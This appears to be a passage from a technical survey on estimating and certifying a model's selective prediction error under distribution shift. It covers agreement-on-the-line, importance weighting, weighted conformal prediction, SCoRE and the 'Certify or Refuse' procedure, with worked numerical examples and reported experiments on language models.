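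Baek and colleagues made agreement more useful by comparing it across domains. Miller, Taori and colleagues had already shown in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, for many shifts, the target accuracy of different models lies close to a straight line when plotted against source accuracy. The axes use the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks lies close to nearly the same line, and measuring it on target data needs no labels. An engineer can thus fit the slope *a* and intercept *b* to the agreement rates and apply them to accuracy:

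Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + *b*

On CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the line gives an estimated target accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% from the line fitted to true accuracies. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on target data and needs at least three models. The models can be checkpoints from a single training run, though the errors are then slightly larger.

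ALine-D was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight target sets where the relationship held, compared with 0.7 to 4.4 for ATC. It was off by about 5 points on the Camelyon17 slides and the wildlife photos. In both cases, the agreement rates did not form a line, so an engineer could have seen without labels that the estimate was doubtful, a check that ATC does not offer.

All these comparisons concern accuracy over whole target datasets. Li and colleagues add other measures, such as sensitivity and precision, and estimates for each class, but a class still contains both confident and doubtful answers. None of the comparisons includes a test in which the estimate is used to set an abstention threshold and error is then measured on the answered inputs, so it is unknown how well any of these methods would keep selective error at a promised level. Agreement-on-the-line is also the hardest to adapt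 to selective prediction, since each model in the set would accept different inputs.

### Language models

Agreement-on-the-line works well for language models that share a task and have been fine-tuned in different enough ways. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests it on GPT-2, OPT and Llama models trained on SQuAD and then applied to questions about other kinds of text. The table shows errors as a percentage of the true score.

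| Target questions | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| New York Times articles | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The comparison somewhat favors ALine-D, because it estimated the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while ATC had to estimate exact matches. ALine-D also needs models that differ in the right way. In tests with a single base model, starting each run with a different random output layer gave an error of 3.5% on the Reddit questions, but changing only the order of the training data gave 9.6%. ALine-D fails for models used without fine-tuning, including the common case of a language model that is simply prompted. The relationship it relies on also does not hold for every question dataset. One exception is SearchQA, the target dataset on which Kamath and colleagues' BERT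 model did worst.

For prompted models, a second model can instead check individual answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give one model's answer to another and measure how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. This takes one pass through the second model, without generating text. On the MMLU exam, the resulting score had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It beat that baseline for 12 of 15 pairs of models, all with at most 8 billion parameters. But when Llama-3-8B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions without passages, AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

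Gorbett and Jana suggest using the score for abstention without any labels or threshold calibration. But even with a better ranking, an engineer needs some labels or an assumption about the shift to find the threshold that gives an error of 10%.

Current language models disagree often enough for a second model's answer to be informative, although comparing answers doesn't reveal errors the models share. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 38% of questions on MMLU-Pro and 17 to 32% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

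In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified the difficulties students had in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels. Their majority vote had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.57 with the reference, no better than the 0.60 of the best single model. The more elaborate Dawid-Skene model estimates each annotator's error rates from the votes alone, but it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models with shared training data violate this assumption. Retraining an ensemble on the target inputs is one way to make its members disagree where they are wrong.

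### Why no label-free rule always works

No method that sets a threshold without target labels can succeed under every shift. Suppose two worlds have the same model, labeled source data and target inputs, but the target labels make all the model's answers right in world A and wrong in world B. A rule that uses no target labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it sets the same threshold. If the model answers any inputs at that threshold, its selective error is 0% in world A and 100% in world B. If it answers none, it avoids errors in world B but has zero coverage in world A, where it could safely have answered every input. Choosing the threshold at random does not help, because the threshold would have the same distribution in both worlds.

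The same problem arises in less extreme worlds. In the example with confidence bands, suppose the error in the middle band is 20% in one world and 40% in the other. At a threshold of 0.70, the selective error is 11.4% in the first and 20.6% in the second, although the confidence scores are identical. The label-free check of agreement-on-the-line has the same limit, because agreement depends only on the models' answers and the points therefore form the same line in both worlds. A good fit is evidence only to the extent that the new shift resembles those on which researchers have tested the method.

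Garg and colleagues prove a general version for overall accuracy. Suppose two different relations between target inputs and labels are both consistent with the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift. With two classes, one can then build a classifier that, wherever the relations differ, predicts the class that is less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error is higher under the first relation, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which relation is true. A given classifier may not have this problem. For example, if the relations differ only in which of two classes is correct for an input, and the classifier predicts a third class for that input, its error is the same under both relations.

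### Assumptions that remove the problem

The covariate shift assumption rules out the two worlds if every kind of target input also occurs in the source domain, because the source labels then determine the probability of each label given an input. The label shift assumption also rules them out if the classes produce sufficiently distinct patterns of inputs, because the mix of target inputs then determines the new class proportions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for shifts in which the labels and a few features change together.

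The engineer still has to know which assumption holds, because label shift and covariate shift could produce the same unlabeled mailbox. In the first section's mailbox example, messages that once had an even chance of being spam have an 86% chance after spam becomes more common, assuming label shift. Under covariate shift, the chance is still 50%. If a filter marks all such messages as spam, 14% of those decisions are wrong under label shift and 50% under covariate shift.

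Particular estimates can be correct under narrower assumptions. If accuracy at each confidence level is the same in the source and target domains, the bands method gives the correct selective error at every threshold, even if the labels of individual inputs remain uncertain. ATC estimates overall accuracy correctly if the target domain has as many errors above *t* as right answers below *t*, but this condition does not determine selective error.

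Unlabeled data cannot confirm these assumptions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to calculate a model's average loss in a target population without target labels, even when some source labels are missing. Their result requires that the shift is covariate shift, that the density ratio is bounded, and that whether a source label is missing depends only on recorded features. They note that the observed data cannot directly test the covariate shift condition or the missing-label condition. Even a small random sample of labeled target inputs can expose a badly wrong assumption.

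## Importance weighting: controlling error with source labels and target inputs

Under covariate shift, labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs are enough to estimate selective error in the target domain. Importance weighting does this by counting each source example in proportion to its density ratio. The method changes only the threshold, not the model or its confidence score.

### The identity

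Write *A* = 1 if the selective predictor answers an input and 0 if it abstains, and *L* = 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Selective error in the target domain is the share of inputs answered wrongly divided by the share answered:

target selective error = E_target[*L* · *A*] / E_target[*A*]

The density ratio is *w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*). Two steps turn both averages into averages over source data.

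1. Under covariate shift, a fixed model has the same chance of error on a given input *x* in both domains. The numerator is therefore the sum, over all answered inputs, of *p*_target(*x*) times that chance.
2. Replace *p*_target(*x*) with *w*(*x*) · *p*_source(*x*) in the numerator and the denominator.

The result uses only source labels and density ratios:

target selective error = E_source[*w* · *L* · *A*] / E_source[*w* · *A*]

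On a labeled source sample, this is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for average loss without abstention.

Suppose a system receives easy and hard questions. Easy questions make up 80% of the source domain and 20% of the target domain, so the density ratio is 0.25 for easy questions and 4 for hard ones. The system answers half of each kind, with a selective error of 5% on easy questions and 25% on hard ones. The table shows 1,000 labeled source examples.

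| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source examples | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Answered wrongly | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Weight of the answers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Weight of the wrong answers | 5 | 100 | 105 |

Selective error is 45/500, or 9%, in the source domain and 105/500, or 21%, in the target domain. An engineer with a 10% error target would accept this threshold on the unweighted data but reject it on the weighted data. To choose a threshold, the engineer repeats the calculation at each candidate threshold and keeps the most permissive one that meets the target.

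Models usually abstain more often on hard questions, and the denominator accounts for that. If the system answered 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and its selective error on each kind stayed the same, the weighted error would be 88/480, or 18.3%. The denominator also gives an estimate of target coverage, here 48%, which the engineer can compare with the coverage on unlabeled target inputs. A mismatch means that the weights are wrong, but wrong weights can also produce a match.

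### How many labels the weighted sample is worth

A weighted estimate is noisier than an unweighted one from the same number of examples. In the table, the 100 answered hard questions carry 80% of the weight. The effective sample size converts a weighted sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted examples:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the 1,000 source labels, Σ*w* is 1,000 and Σ*w*² is 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250, so the effective sample size is about 308. For the 500 answered examples, it is about 154. The estimate of 21% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for 500 answered examples from the target domain.

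As the sample grows, the effective share of the labels approaches one divided by the average density ratio of target inputs, which is 1/3.25 in this example. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove this limit and show that adding features to the input cannot raise it. With five independent features, each shifted as much as the question type is here, 1,000 source labels would have an effective sample size below three, even if the engineer knew every density ratio exactly.

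### Estimating the density ratio

A common way to estimate the ratio is to pool unlabeled inputs from both domains and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives input *x* a probability *p*(*x*) of coming from the target domain, the estimated density ratio is

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (1 − *p*(*x*)) × *n*_source / *n*_target

where the last factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. In a pool of 1,000 source and 4,000 target questions, 3,200 of the 3,400 hard questions come from the target domain. The odds are 16 to 1, and multiplying by 1/4 gives the correct ratio of 4. The method needs accurate probabilities, and a domain classifier that is too confident produces weights that are too extreme. An error that multiplies every weight by the same constant does no harm, because it cancels in the identity.

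Direct methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. Least-squares importance fitting, one of several that Kimura and Hino describe, chooses a function *r* that minimizes the average squared distance between *r* and *w* over source inputs. The true ratio *w* is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it:

E_source[(*r* − *w*)²] = E_source[*r*²] − 2 E_target[*r*] + constant

Both averages on the right come from unlabeled inputs. Kimura and Hino warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the domains differ greatly. One remedy, telescoping estimation, creates a chain of intermediate datasets between the two domains and multiplies the ratios between neighboring datasets.

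A loss model, which predicts from each input how likely the main model is to be wrong, can offset some of the error in the weights. Averaging its predictions over target inputs gives a separate estimate of the main model's error. Ulichney and Coston combine this estimate with weighting in a bias-corrected estimator. On intensive-care records, their estimator tracked a model's average loss in the target population more closely than standard plug-in estimates did. They did not study selective error.

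### Where weighting fails

With raw text or images, a domain classifier can often separate the domains almost perfectly. Nearly all source examples then get a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few others. Using fewer features makes the weights more even, but it requires a stronger assumption than covariate shift on the full input. Among inputs that share the chosen features, the chance of error must be the same in both domains. *Mandoline* (2021) estimates the ratio on user-defined slices of the data, such as questions containing a negation. The confidence-band method in the previous section is an extreme case of using fewer features.

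Density ratios can also be unbounded, even when every target input could occur in the source domain. In an example from *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and target inputs have density −log *x*, so the ratio goes to infinity as *x* approaches 0.

Clipping the largest weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate, a trade-off that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also notes. If the engineer clipped the weight of hard questions at 2, the estimated error in the example would fall from 21% to 18.3%. Clipping will often produce this unsafe underestimate, because the examples with the largest weights are the most typical of the target domain, where models tend to make more errors.

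Another way to limit the weights is to divide the target density by the density of a mixture of both domains. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 2. In the example, the weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and the effective sample size rises from 308 to 640. But the estimated error is now 15%, the selective error on the mixture. Liu, Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the relative ratio, truncating it and converting it back into an ordinary density ratio.

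Reweighting source examples cannot account for target inputs that never occur in the source domain. Suppose 10% of the answered target questions are of a third kind, absent from the source data, and selective error on the rest is 21%. Overall selective error could then be anywhere from 18.9% to 28.9%. To make the estimate valid again, the system would have to recognize the new questions and abstain on them.

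Weighting also fails when the correct answers to the same inputs change. Suppose the facts have changed since annotators wrote the source labels, so that the model gets 40% of its answers to hard target questions wrong instead of 25%. The estimate stays at 21% because the inputs and their weights haven't changed, but the true selective error is 33%. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes prediction intervals that stay valid if the distribution of labels given an input changes by no more than a stated amount. Similarly, if the chance of error on any answered input rises by at most 5 points, selective error is at most 5 points above the 21% estimate, or 26%.

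### Three different guarantees

Researchers use density ratios to control three quantities: how often a set of answers misses the right one, the average loss over all inputs, and selective error. A guarantee that bounds either of the first two does not bound selective error at the same level.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, produces a set of answers for each input. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method. Each labeled source example receives a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of these scores, with each example weighted by its density ratio. The percentile calculation also includes the new input, with its own weight and an infinite score because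 its right answer is unknown. The set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

In the example, the 1,000 source labels have a total weight of 1,000, so a new hard question contributes 0.4% of the total. A new question with a weight above 111 would contribute more than 10%, which would make its cut-off infinite. Its set would be valid but useless, because it would contain every possible answer.

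Papers call the rate at which the sets contain the right answer "coverage", which differs from the share of inputs that a selective predictor answers. A system could answer only when its set contains a single answer. If 10% of all sets miss the right answer and 40% contain a single answer, all the misses could fall within that 40%, giving a selective error of 25%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the weighted guarantee to average loss, if the loss can only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. When an abstention counts as zero loss, the average loss is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. It is 10.5% in the example, where the system answers half of its inputs and 21% of its answers are wrong. A system could meet a 10% limit on average loss even if half of its answers were wrong, as long as it answered only 20% of its inputs.

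Selective error is harder to control because both the errors and the number of answers change with the threshold. Multiplying out the fraction gives a condition on a single average. Selective error is at most α when

E_source[*w* · *A* · (*L* − α)] ≤ 0

Each wrong answer adds *w*(1 − α), each right answer subtracts *w*α, and abstentions contribute nothing. In the example, the total is −20 for a 25% error target and +5 for a 20% target. Certifying a target also requires ruling out that a negative total arose by chance.

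### Certifying selective error with weights

If the density ratios are known exactly, the engineer can use the certification method from the first section again after rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. In the example, this keeps all 200 hard questions and an average of 50 easy ones, which together form a random sample from the target domain. Because this discards three quarters of the labels, the engineer needs about 88 answered source examples to keep 22, the minimum for a 10% error target at 90% confidence.

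*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the labels by putting the weights directly into the Learn then Test procedure. Its theory includes a guarantee for the average loss within a chosen subset of inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing the answered inputs as this subset gives a guarantee on selective error. Its own method also guarantees a minimum coverage. A threshold certified by the procedure of Almeida and colleagues meets the error target in the target domain with the stated confidence. This guarantee requires covariate shift and, if the engineer estimates the density ratios, an assumption about their accuracy.

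Almeida and colleagues instead limit the false positive rate in a synthetic fraud-detection task and, in an image task, how often the predicted set of classes omits the correct one. Weighting was less conservative than rejection sampling in both tasks, so it missed fewer frauds and produced smaller sets. They do not report how much coverage a selective predictor would keep at a fixed error rate.

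Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, test selective error under a shift more directly. Their method, SCoRE, decides which inputs to answer in a batch of *m* target inputs. It gives each input an e-value, a non-negative number whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. A high e-value is therefore evidence that the answer is right. For right-or-wrong answers, the procedure is roughly as follows:

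1. Find the most permissive cut-off on the confidence score at which the estimated selective error is at most α. Inputs that fail this cut-off receive an e-value of zero.
2. For each remaining input, divide the total weight of the source examples and the new input by the weight of the wrong source answers that pass the cut-off plus the weight of the new input. The new input counts as wrong because its label is unknown.
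3. Answer the largest group of *k* inputs in which every e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*).

An answered input has an e-value *e* of at least *m*/(α*k*), so its loss *L* is at most *L* · *e* · α*k*/*m*. Summing over the answered inputs and dividing by *k* shows that the share of wrong answers is at most α/*m* times the sum of *L* · *e* over all *m* inputs. Each product *L* · *e* has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of wrong answers is at most α.

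In the easy-and-hard example, suppose the batch has 100 inputs, 50 of them pass the cut-off, and the error target is 25%. The required e-value is 100/(0.25 × 50) = 8. A hard question has an e-value of 1,004/109 = 9.2 and an easy one has 9.5, so the system answers all 50. With a 20% target, the required e-value would be 10, so the system would need a stricter cut-off.

SCoRE controls the expected error rate over repeated batches, while Almeida and colleagues' procedure certifies a particular threshold with high confidence. The difference matters when a system often abstains on entire batches, because SCoRE counts those batches as having zero error. If half of the batches contained no answers and 20% of the answers in each of the others were wrong, the average error rate would be 10%. With large batches, the expected error rate approaches ordinary selective error.

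SCoRE's guarantee holds for any number of source labels if the density ratios are exact. With estimated ratios, it holds only in the limit, as the estimates converge to the true ratios. For a version with specially balanced weights, the guarantee also holds in the limit if a model of the loss is accurate, even when the estimated ratios are not.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on drug discovery, where answering means choosing a molecule for further development. The loss for a molecule that turned out to be inactive was a development cost, scaled to between 0 and 1. One dataset had 906 molecules, with 30% used as labeled calibration data. They created a shift by making molecules with a molecular weight far from 400 more common in the target data, then estimated the density ratios with a classifier. Over 100 runs, the average cost per chosen molecule stayed within the set limit.

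This shift was mild. The formula that created it makes no molecule more than twice as likely as another to enter the target data, so 1,000 source labels would still be worth at least 889, compared with 308 in the example above. SCoRE also controlled the error in simulations with three other shifts, again with estimated ratios. Its language-model experiment, on chest X-ray reports, used a random split of the data, so it did not test domain shift.

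### Prediction sets for language models

Lin and colleagues adapt weighted conformal prediction to language models. They consider density ratios infeasible to estimate on raw text, so they first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. They then train a classifier to distinguish source embeddings from target embeddings and calculate the density ratios from its probabilities. Embeddings still typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, so a prompt from a very different domain can have an enormous weight.

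To keep such a prompt from getting a set of all possible answers, they replace its weight with the largest weight among the labeled source examples. In the easy-and-hard example, a question with a weight of 200 would then add 4 to the total, and its cut-off would stay finite. The same cut-off applies to every target prompt, so the engineer computes it only once. A larger replacement weight makes the sets more conservative, while a smaller one risks leaving out the right answer too often when the shift is large.

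Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, using different subjects as domains. Its prediction sets contained the right answer at closer to the target rate than standard conformal prediction's sets did, especially when the shift was large. The method produces a set of answers and has no rule for abstaining, so these results do not include coverage at a fixed selective error.

Estimated ratios can also make weighted conformal prediction fail. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, found that the method's prediction sets can miss the right answer much too often when the ratio is unbounded or has to be learned. They attribute this to overfitting the ratio and to a noisy cut-off, and propose clipping the weights. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio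 Regularization*, avoid estimating the ratio. Their sets contain the right answer at the desired rate, up to a small error, and their method outperformed existing ones in tests that included MMLU questions.

### Recalibrating confidence with weights

Density ratios can also correct the confidence scores. Weighted temperature scaling chooses the temperature that minimizes the loss on labeled source examples, with each example's loss multiplied by its density ratio. If all 500 answers in the easy-and-hard example had the same confidence, ordinary recalibration would set it to 0.91 and weighted recalibration would set it to 0.79, the accuracy of those answers in the target domain. After weighted recalibration, the average-confidence estimate from the previous section would give the correct selective error of 21%.

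The corrected score would still be the same for easy questions, where 95% of the answers are right, and hard ones, where 75% are, so no threshold on this score could meet a 10% error target. A calibrator that also received the question type could rank the easy questions higher. The system could then answer only those, which would give a selective error of 5% at 10% coverage.

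## Certify or Refuse: guaranteeing a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error

At the end of the easy-and-hard example, a system that answered only easy questions had a selective error of 5% but left 90% of the target inputs unanswered. A guarantee on selective error alone allows this, and would also allow a system to answer only one input in a thousand. The weighted procedure of Almeida and colleagues, for instance, bounds the error at whatever coverage the threshold gives. An operator who relies on the system to reduce human work also needs a minimum coverage.

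*Certify or Refuse*, by Liu and colleagues, gives a procedure that either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one. The probability that it certifies a threshold with a selective error above α or a coverage below β in the target domain is at most δ.

### The procedure

The method uses labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. It assumes covariate shift and a known upper limit *B* on the density ratio. Before looking at the data, the engineer fixes a list of thresholds and divides the input space into *K* cells, within each of which the density ratio must be constant. The procedure then has six steps:

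1. Split the source examples into two parts, and do the same with the target inputs.
2. Use one part of each to estimate the density ratio in every cell. The estimate is the cell's share of the target inputs divided by its share of the source examples, capped at *B*.
3. For each threshold, calculate a safety margin ρ that covers the likely errors in these ratios among the answered inputs.
4. Run the error test on the remaining source examples. Average *w* · *A* · (*L* − α), the quantity from the previous section that is at most zero when selective error meets the target, and compute an upper confidence bound on it. The threshold passes if the bound is at most −ρ.
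5. Run the coverage test on the remaining target inputs. The threshold passes if a lower confidence bound on the share answered is at least β.
6. Certify the threshold with the highest coverage bound among those that pass both tests. If there are none, refuse.

The error test uses −ρ instead of zero because errors in the estimated ratios can move the average by up to ρ. The coverage test needs no density ratios because it counts answers on target inputs. Half of δ goes to the ratio estimates, a quarter to the error tests and a quarter to the coverage tests, with each quarter split equally among the thresholds. With 50 thresholds and δ = 5%, each test is allowed a failure probability of 0.025%.

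The error test usually needs far more data than the coverage test. In the easy-and-hard example, the system answers half of the target inputs with an error of 21%. Suppose the error target is 25% and the minimum coverage is 45%. With 1,000 target inputs, a 95% lower bound on coverage is about 47%, so the coverage test passes. With 1,000 source labels, the average in the error test is −0.020 with a standard error of 0.017, so a 95% upper bound is about +0.009. This is above zero, so the threshold fails, even with exact density ratios and no other thresholds to test. Passing would take about 2,000 labels.

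After a refusal, the procedure reports which test failed. If no threshold passed the coverage test, Liu and colleagues recommend collecting more target inputs. If some passed it but all of those failed the error test, they recommend collecting more source labels. This advice can be wrong because a list of thresholds normally includes very permissive ones, which pass the coverage test easily. The procedure then reports a failed error test even when more target inputs would have confirmed the coverage of a stricter threshold. It also gives the same report when no threshold can meet both targets, in which case more data cannot help.

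### How much data the two promises need

Imagine a selector that knows each input's true chance of error and answers the safest inputs first. Its coverage can grow until its selective error reaches α. Call this largest possible coverage β\*, and call the difference β\* − β the slack, *s*. The smallest slack at which certification is possible is roughly

*s* ≈ (1/κ) · √(β/*n*) + √(β/*m*)

where *n* is the number of labeled source examples and *m* the number of unlabeled target inputs. The symbol κ (kappa) stands for how far the chance of error exceeds α among the last inputs that the selector answers before reaching β\*.

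For example, take an error target of 10%, a minimum coverage of 50% and a largest possible coverage of 55%. If the last inputs before that limit have a 30% chance of error, κ is 0.2 and *s* is 0.05. Setting each term of the formula equal to *s* gives

*n* ≈ β/(κ*s*)² = 0.5/0.01² = 5,000

*m* ≈ β/*s*² = 0.5/0.05² = 200

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large.

The labeled data has to show that the error is below its target, even though the margin is small. At 55% coverage, wrong answers make up 5.5% of all inputs. Dropping the last 5 points of coverage removes 1.5 points of wrong answers, which leaves 4%, or a selective error of 8%. The procedure cannot use all of this margin, because a threshold with exactly 50% coverage would almost never pass the coverage test. At 52.5% coverage, the selective error is 9%, so there must be enough labels to distinguish 9% from 10%.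 A smaller κ makes this harder, since dropping inputs that are barely worse than the target hardly lowers the error. Halving the slack quadruples both data requirements.

Liu and colleagues prove that data on this scale is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors, when the density ratios are known. They also prove that some cases require at least this much when the error target is between 20% and 90%, the minimum coverage is at most 60% and κ is sufficiently small. Using estimated ratios adds ρ/κ to the slack.

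In simulations with known ratios, the number of labels needed scaled as the slack to the power −2.0, as the formula predicts, and as the slack to the powers −1.6 and −1.8 in two other families of simulated data. The constants were less stable. When Liu and colleagues fitted them at the mildest shift and applied them to three stronger ones, the predicted boundary was typically off by factors of 1.2, 1.9 and 3.4.

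The number of labels needed also depends on the weights of the answered examples rather than those of the whole sample. In 640 simulated cases with estimated ratios, the effective sample size of the answered examples had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of labels needed, while that of the whole source sample had almost no correlation (0.03). The rank correlation for answered examples was only 0.50 in a second set of simulations, where a quarter of the cases reached the sample size limit before the procedure could certify anything.

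### Why a limit on the density ratio is not enough

The fixed cells are a strong assumption, but the method needs something like them. Liu and colleagues prove that if an engineer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, even a limit as low as 2, no sample size is enough for every covariate shift. Their proof sets both the error target and the minimum coverage at 50%.

The proof uses many pairs of small neighboring regions in the input space. In each pair, the model is wrong on 60% of the inputs in one region and 40% in the other. One region is 1.5 times as common in the target domain as in the source domain, and the other is half as common. The pair's error in the target domain is 45% if the region with fewer errors became more common, and 55% if the region with more errors did.

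| Inputs | Share of target domain | Error after favorable shift | Error after unfavorable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly safe | 25% | 48.75% | 48.75% |
| Paired regions | 31.25% | 45% | 55% |
| All others | 43.75% | 60% | 60% |

Answering the top two groups gives a coverage of 56.25%, with a selective error of 46.7% after the favorable shift and 52.2% after the unfavorable one. After the favorable shift, coverage could rise to 75% before the error reached 50%. No threshold meets both the coverage and error targets after the unfavorable shift.

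Source labels can show which region of a pair has more errors, and target inputs can show which region has become more common. Telling the two shifts apart requires both kinds of data from the same pair. If the regions are small enough, hardly any pair contains both kinds of data, so the two shifts produce nearly identical data. A procedure that rarely certifies a bad threshold must then often refuse a good one. When δ is 12.5% or less, there is a favorable case that the procedure refuses at least half of the time.

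A larger sample would solve the problem for regions of a given size, but not for smaller ones. Under covariate shift, unlimited data would distinguish any two worlds, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every shift. Exact density ratios remove the difficulty by showing which regions have become more common. Fixed cells also remove it, because source and target inputs have the same distribution within each cell, which leaves only *K* ratios to estimate.

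### The audit of 1,024 synthetic settings

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data at four strengths of shift, with 256 settings at each strength and at least 1,000 runs per setting. The error target was 20%, δ was 5% and the list had 50 thresholds. A run counted as a violation if the method certified a threshold whose true error or coverage missed its target. The last column counts settings with significantly more violations than allowed.

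| Method | Settings with a certificate | Violations | Settings with too many violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or Refuse, known ratios | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Certify or Refuse, estimated ratios | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncorrected plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Error test without a coverage guarantee | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Worst-case density ratios | 0 | 0 | 0 |

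The plug-in method accepts a threshold whenever its estimated error and coverage meet the targets, with no allowance for sampling error. In about 18% of runs, it accepted a threshold whose true error or coverage missed its target. Assuming the worst possible density ratios avoided these violations but was useless because it never certified any threshold.

Estimating the ratios made the procedure extremely conservative. In one setting with κ*s* = 0.042, the version with known ratios certified a threshold in every run once the sample size reached 16,384, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576, which is 64 times as many. The two versions also divided δ differently, so the ratios may not explain the whole difference. In this setting, the formula without constants gives fewer than 600 labels for any minimum coverage. The formula is useful for comparing settings, but not for deciding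 how many labels to buy.

Liu and colleagues replaced their error test with one based on e-values and inspired by SCoRE, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. With the new test, the procedure certified thresholds slightly more often in 8 settings and equally often in the others.

### SQuAD to NewsQA

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on real data, with labeled SQuAD questions as the source and NewsQA questions as the target. Before examining the data, they set the error target at 10%, the minimum coverage at 60% and δ at 5%. They counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score (F1) with a reference answer was at least 0.5. They tested Llama-3-8B and then a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same questions, with 1,000 resampled runs each. The evaluation set had 4,212 questions, but they do not report how many SQuAD labels and unlabeled NewsQA questions the procedure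 used.

The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs and reported a failed error test each time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full calibration data, 15 of the 64 thresholds passed the coverage test, but none passed the error test. Liu and colleagues then used the NewsQA labels to find the coverage at the best threshold, which the procedure could not know.

| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
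| Runs refused | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Coverage at the best threshold, 10% error target | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| 95% interval for that coverage | 3.5% to 13.0% | 16.0% to 28.1% |
| Runs in which the plug-in method accepted a threshold | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Actual error in those runs | 27.8% | 21.9% |

The refusals were therefore right. Even with all the labels, the stronger model could answer only about a fifth of the questions at a 10% error rate, well short of the required 60%. Doubling the error target to 20% would have raised its coverage to only 52.5%. More source labels, the usual advice after a failed error test, would not have helped either model. The operator would need a better model, a better confidence score or less demanding targets.

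The confidence bounds prevented the bad thresholds that the plug-in method accepted. For Llama-3-8B, the plug-in method accepted a threshold in nearly every run, and the actual error was almost three times the target. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted only one threshold, in a single run, and that one was also bad.

However, a procedure that always refused would have done just as well on the NewsQA test. The tested procedure never certified a threshold there, so the test cannot show whether a certificate on real data would be reliable or how much coverage it would give. In the synthetic audit, the version with estimated ratios certified nothing in at least 575 settings where the version with known ratios found a threshold, so a refusal is weak evidence that the targets cannot be met.

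A small labeled sample of the target domain would have been more informative. At the threshold the plug-in method accepted, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers 61.4% of NewsQA questions with an error of 21.9%. In a labeled sample of 80 random questions, it would answer about 50 and get about 11 wrong. If the true error were 10%, 11 or more mistakes in 50 answers would occur less than 1% of the time.

### What depends on the cells and on covariate shift

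Using more cells can follow the shift more closely but requires more data. With a single cell, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the method ignores the shift. In the easy-and-hard example, it would estimate selective error at 9% instead of 21%. In the simulations with a sample size of about a million, the procedure certified a threshold in every run with 4 cells, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16.

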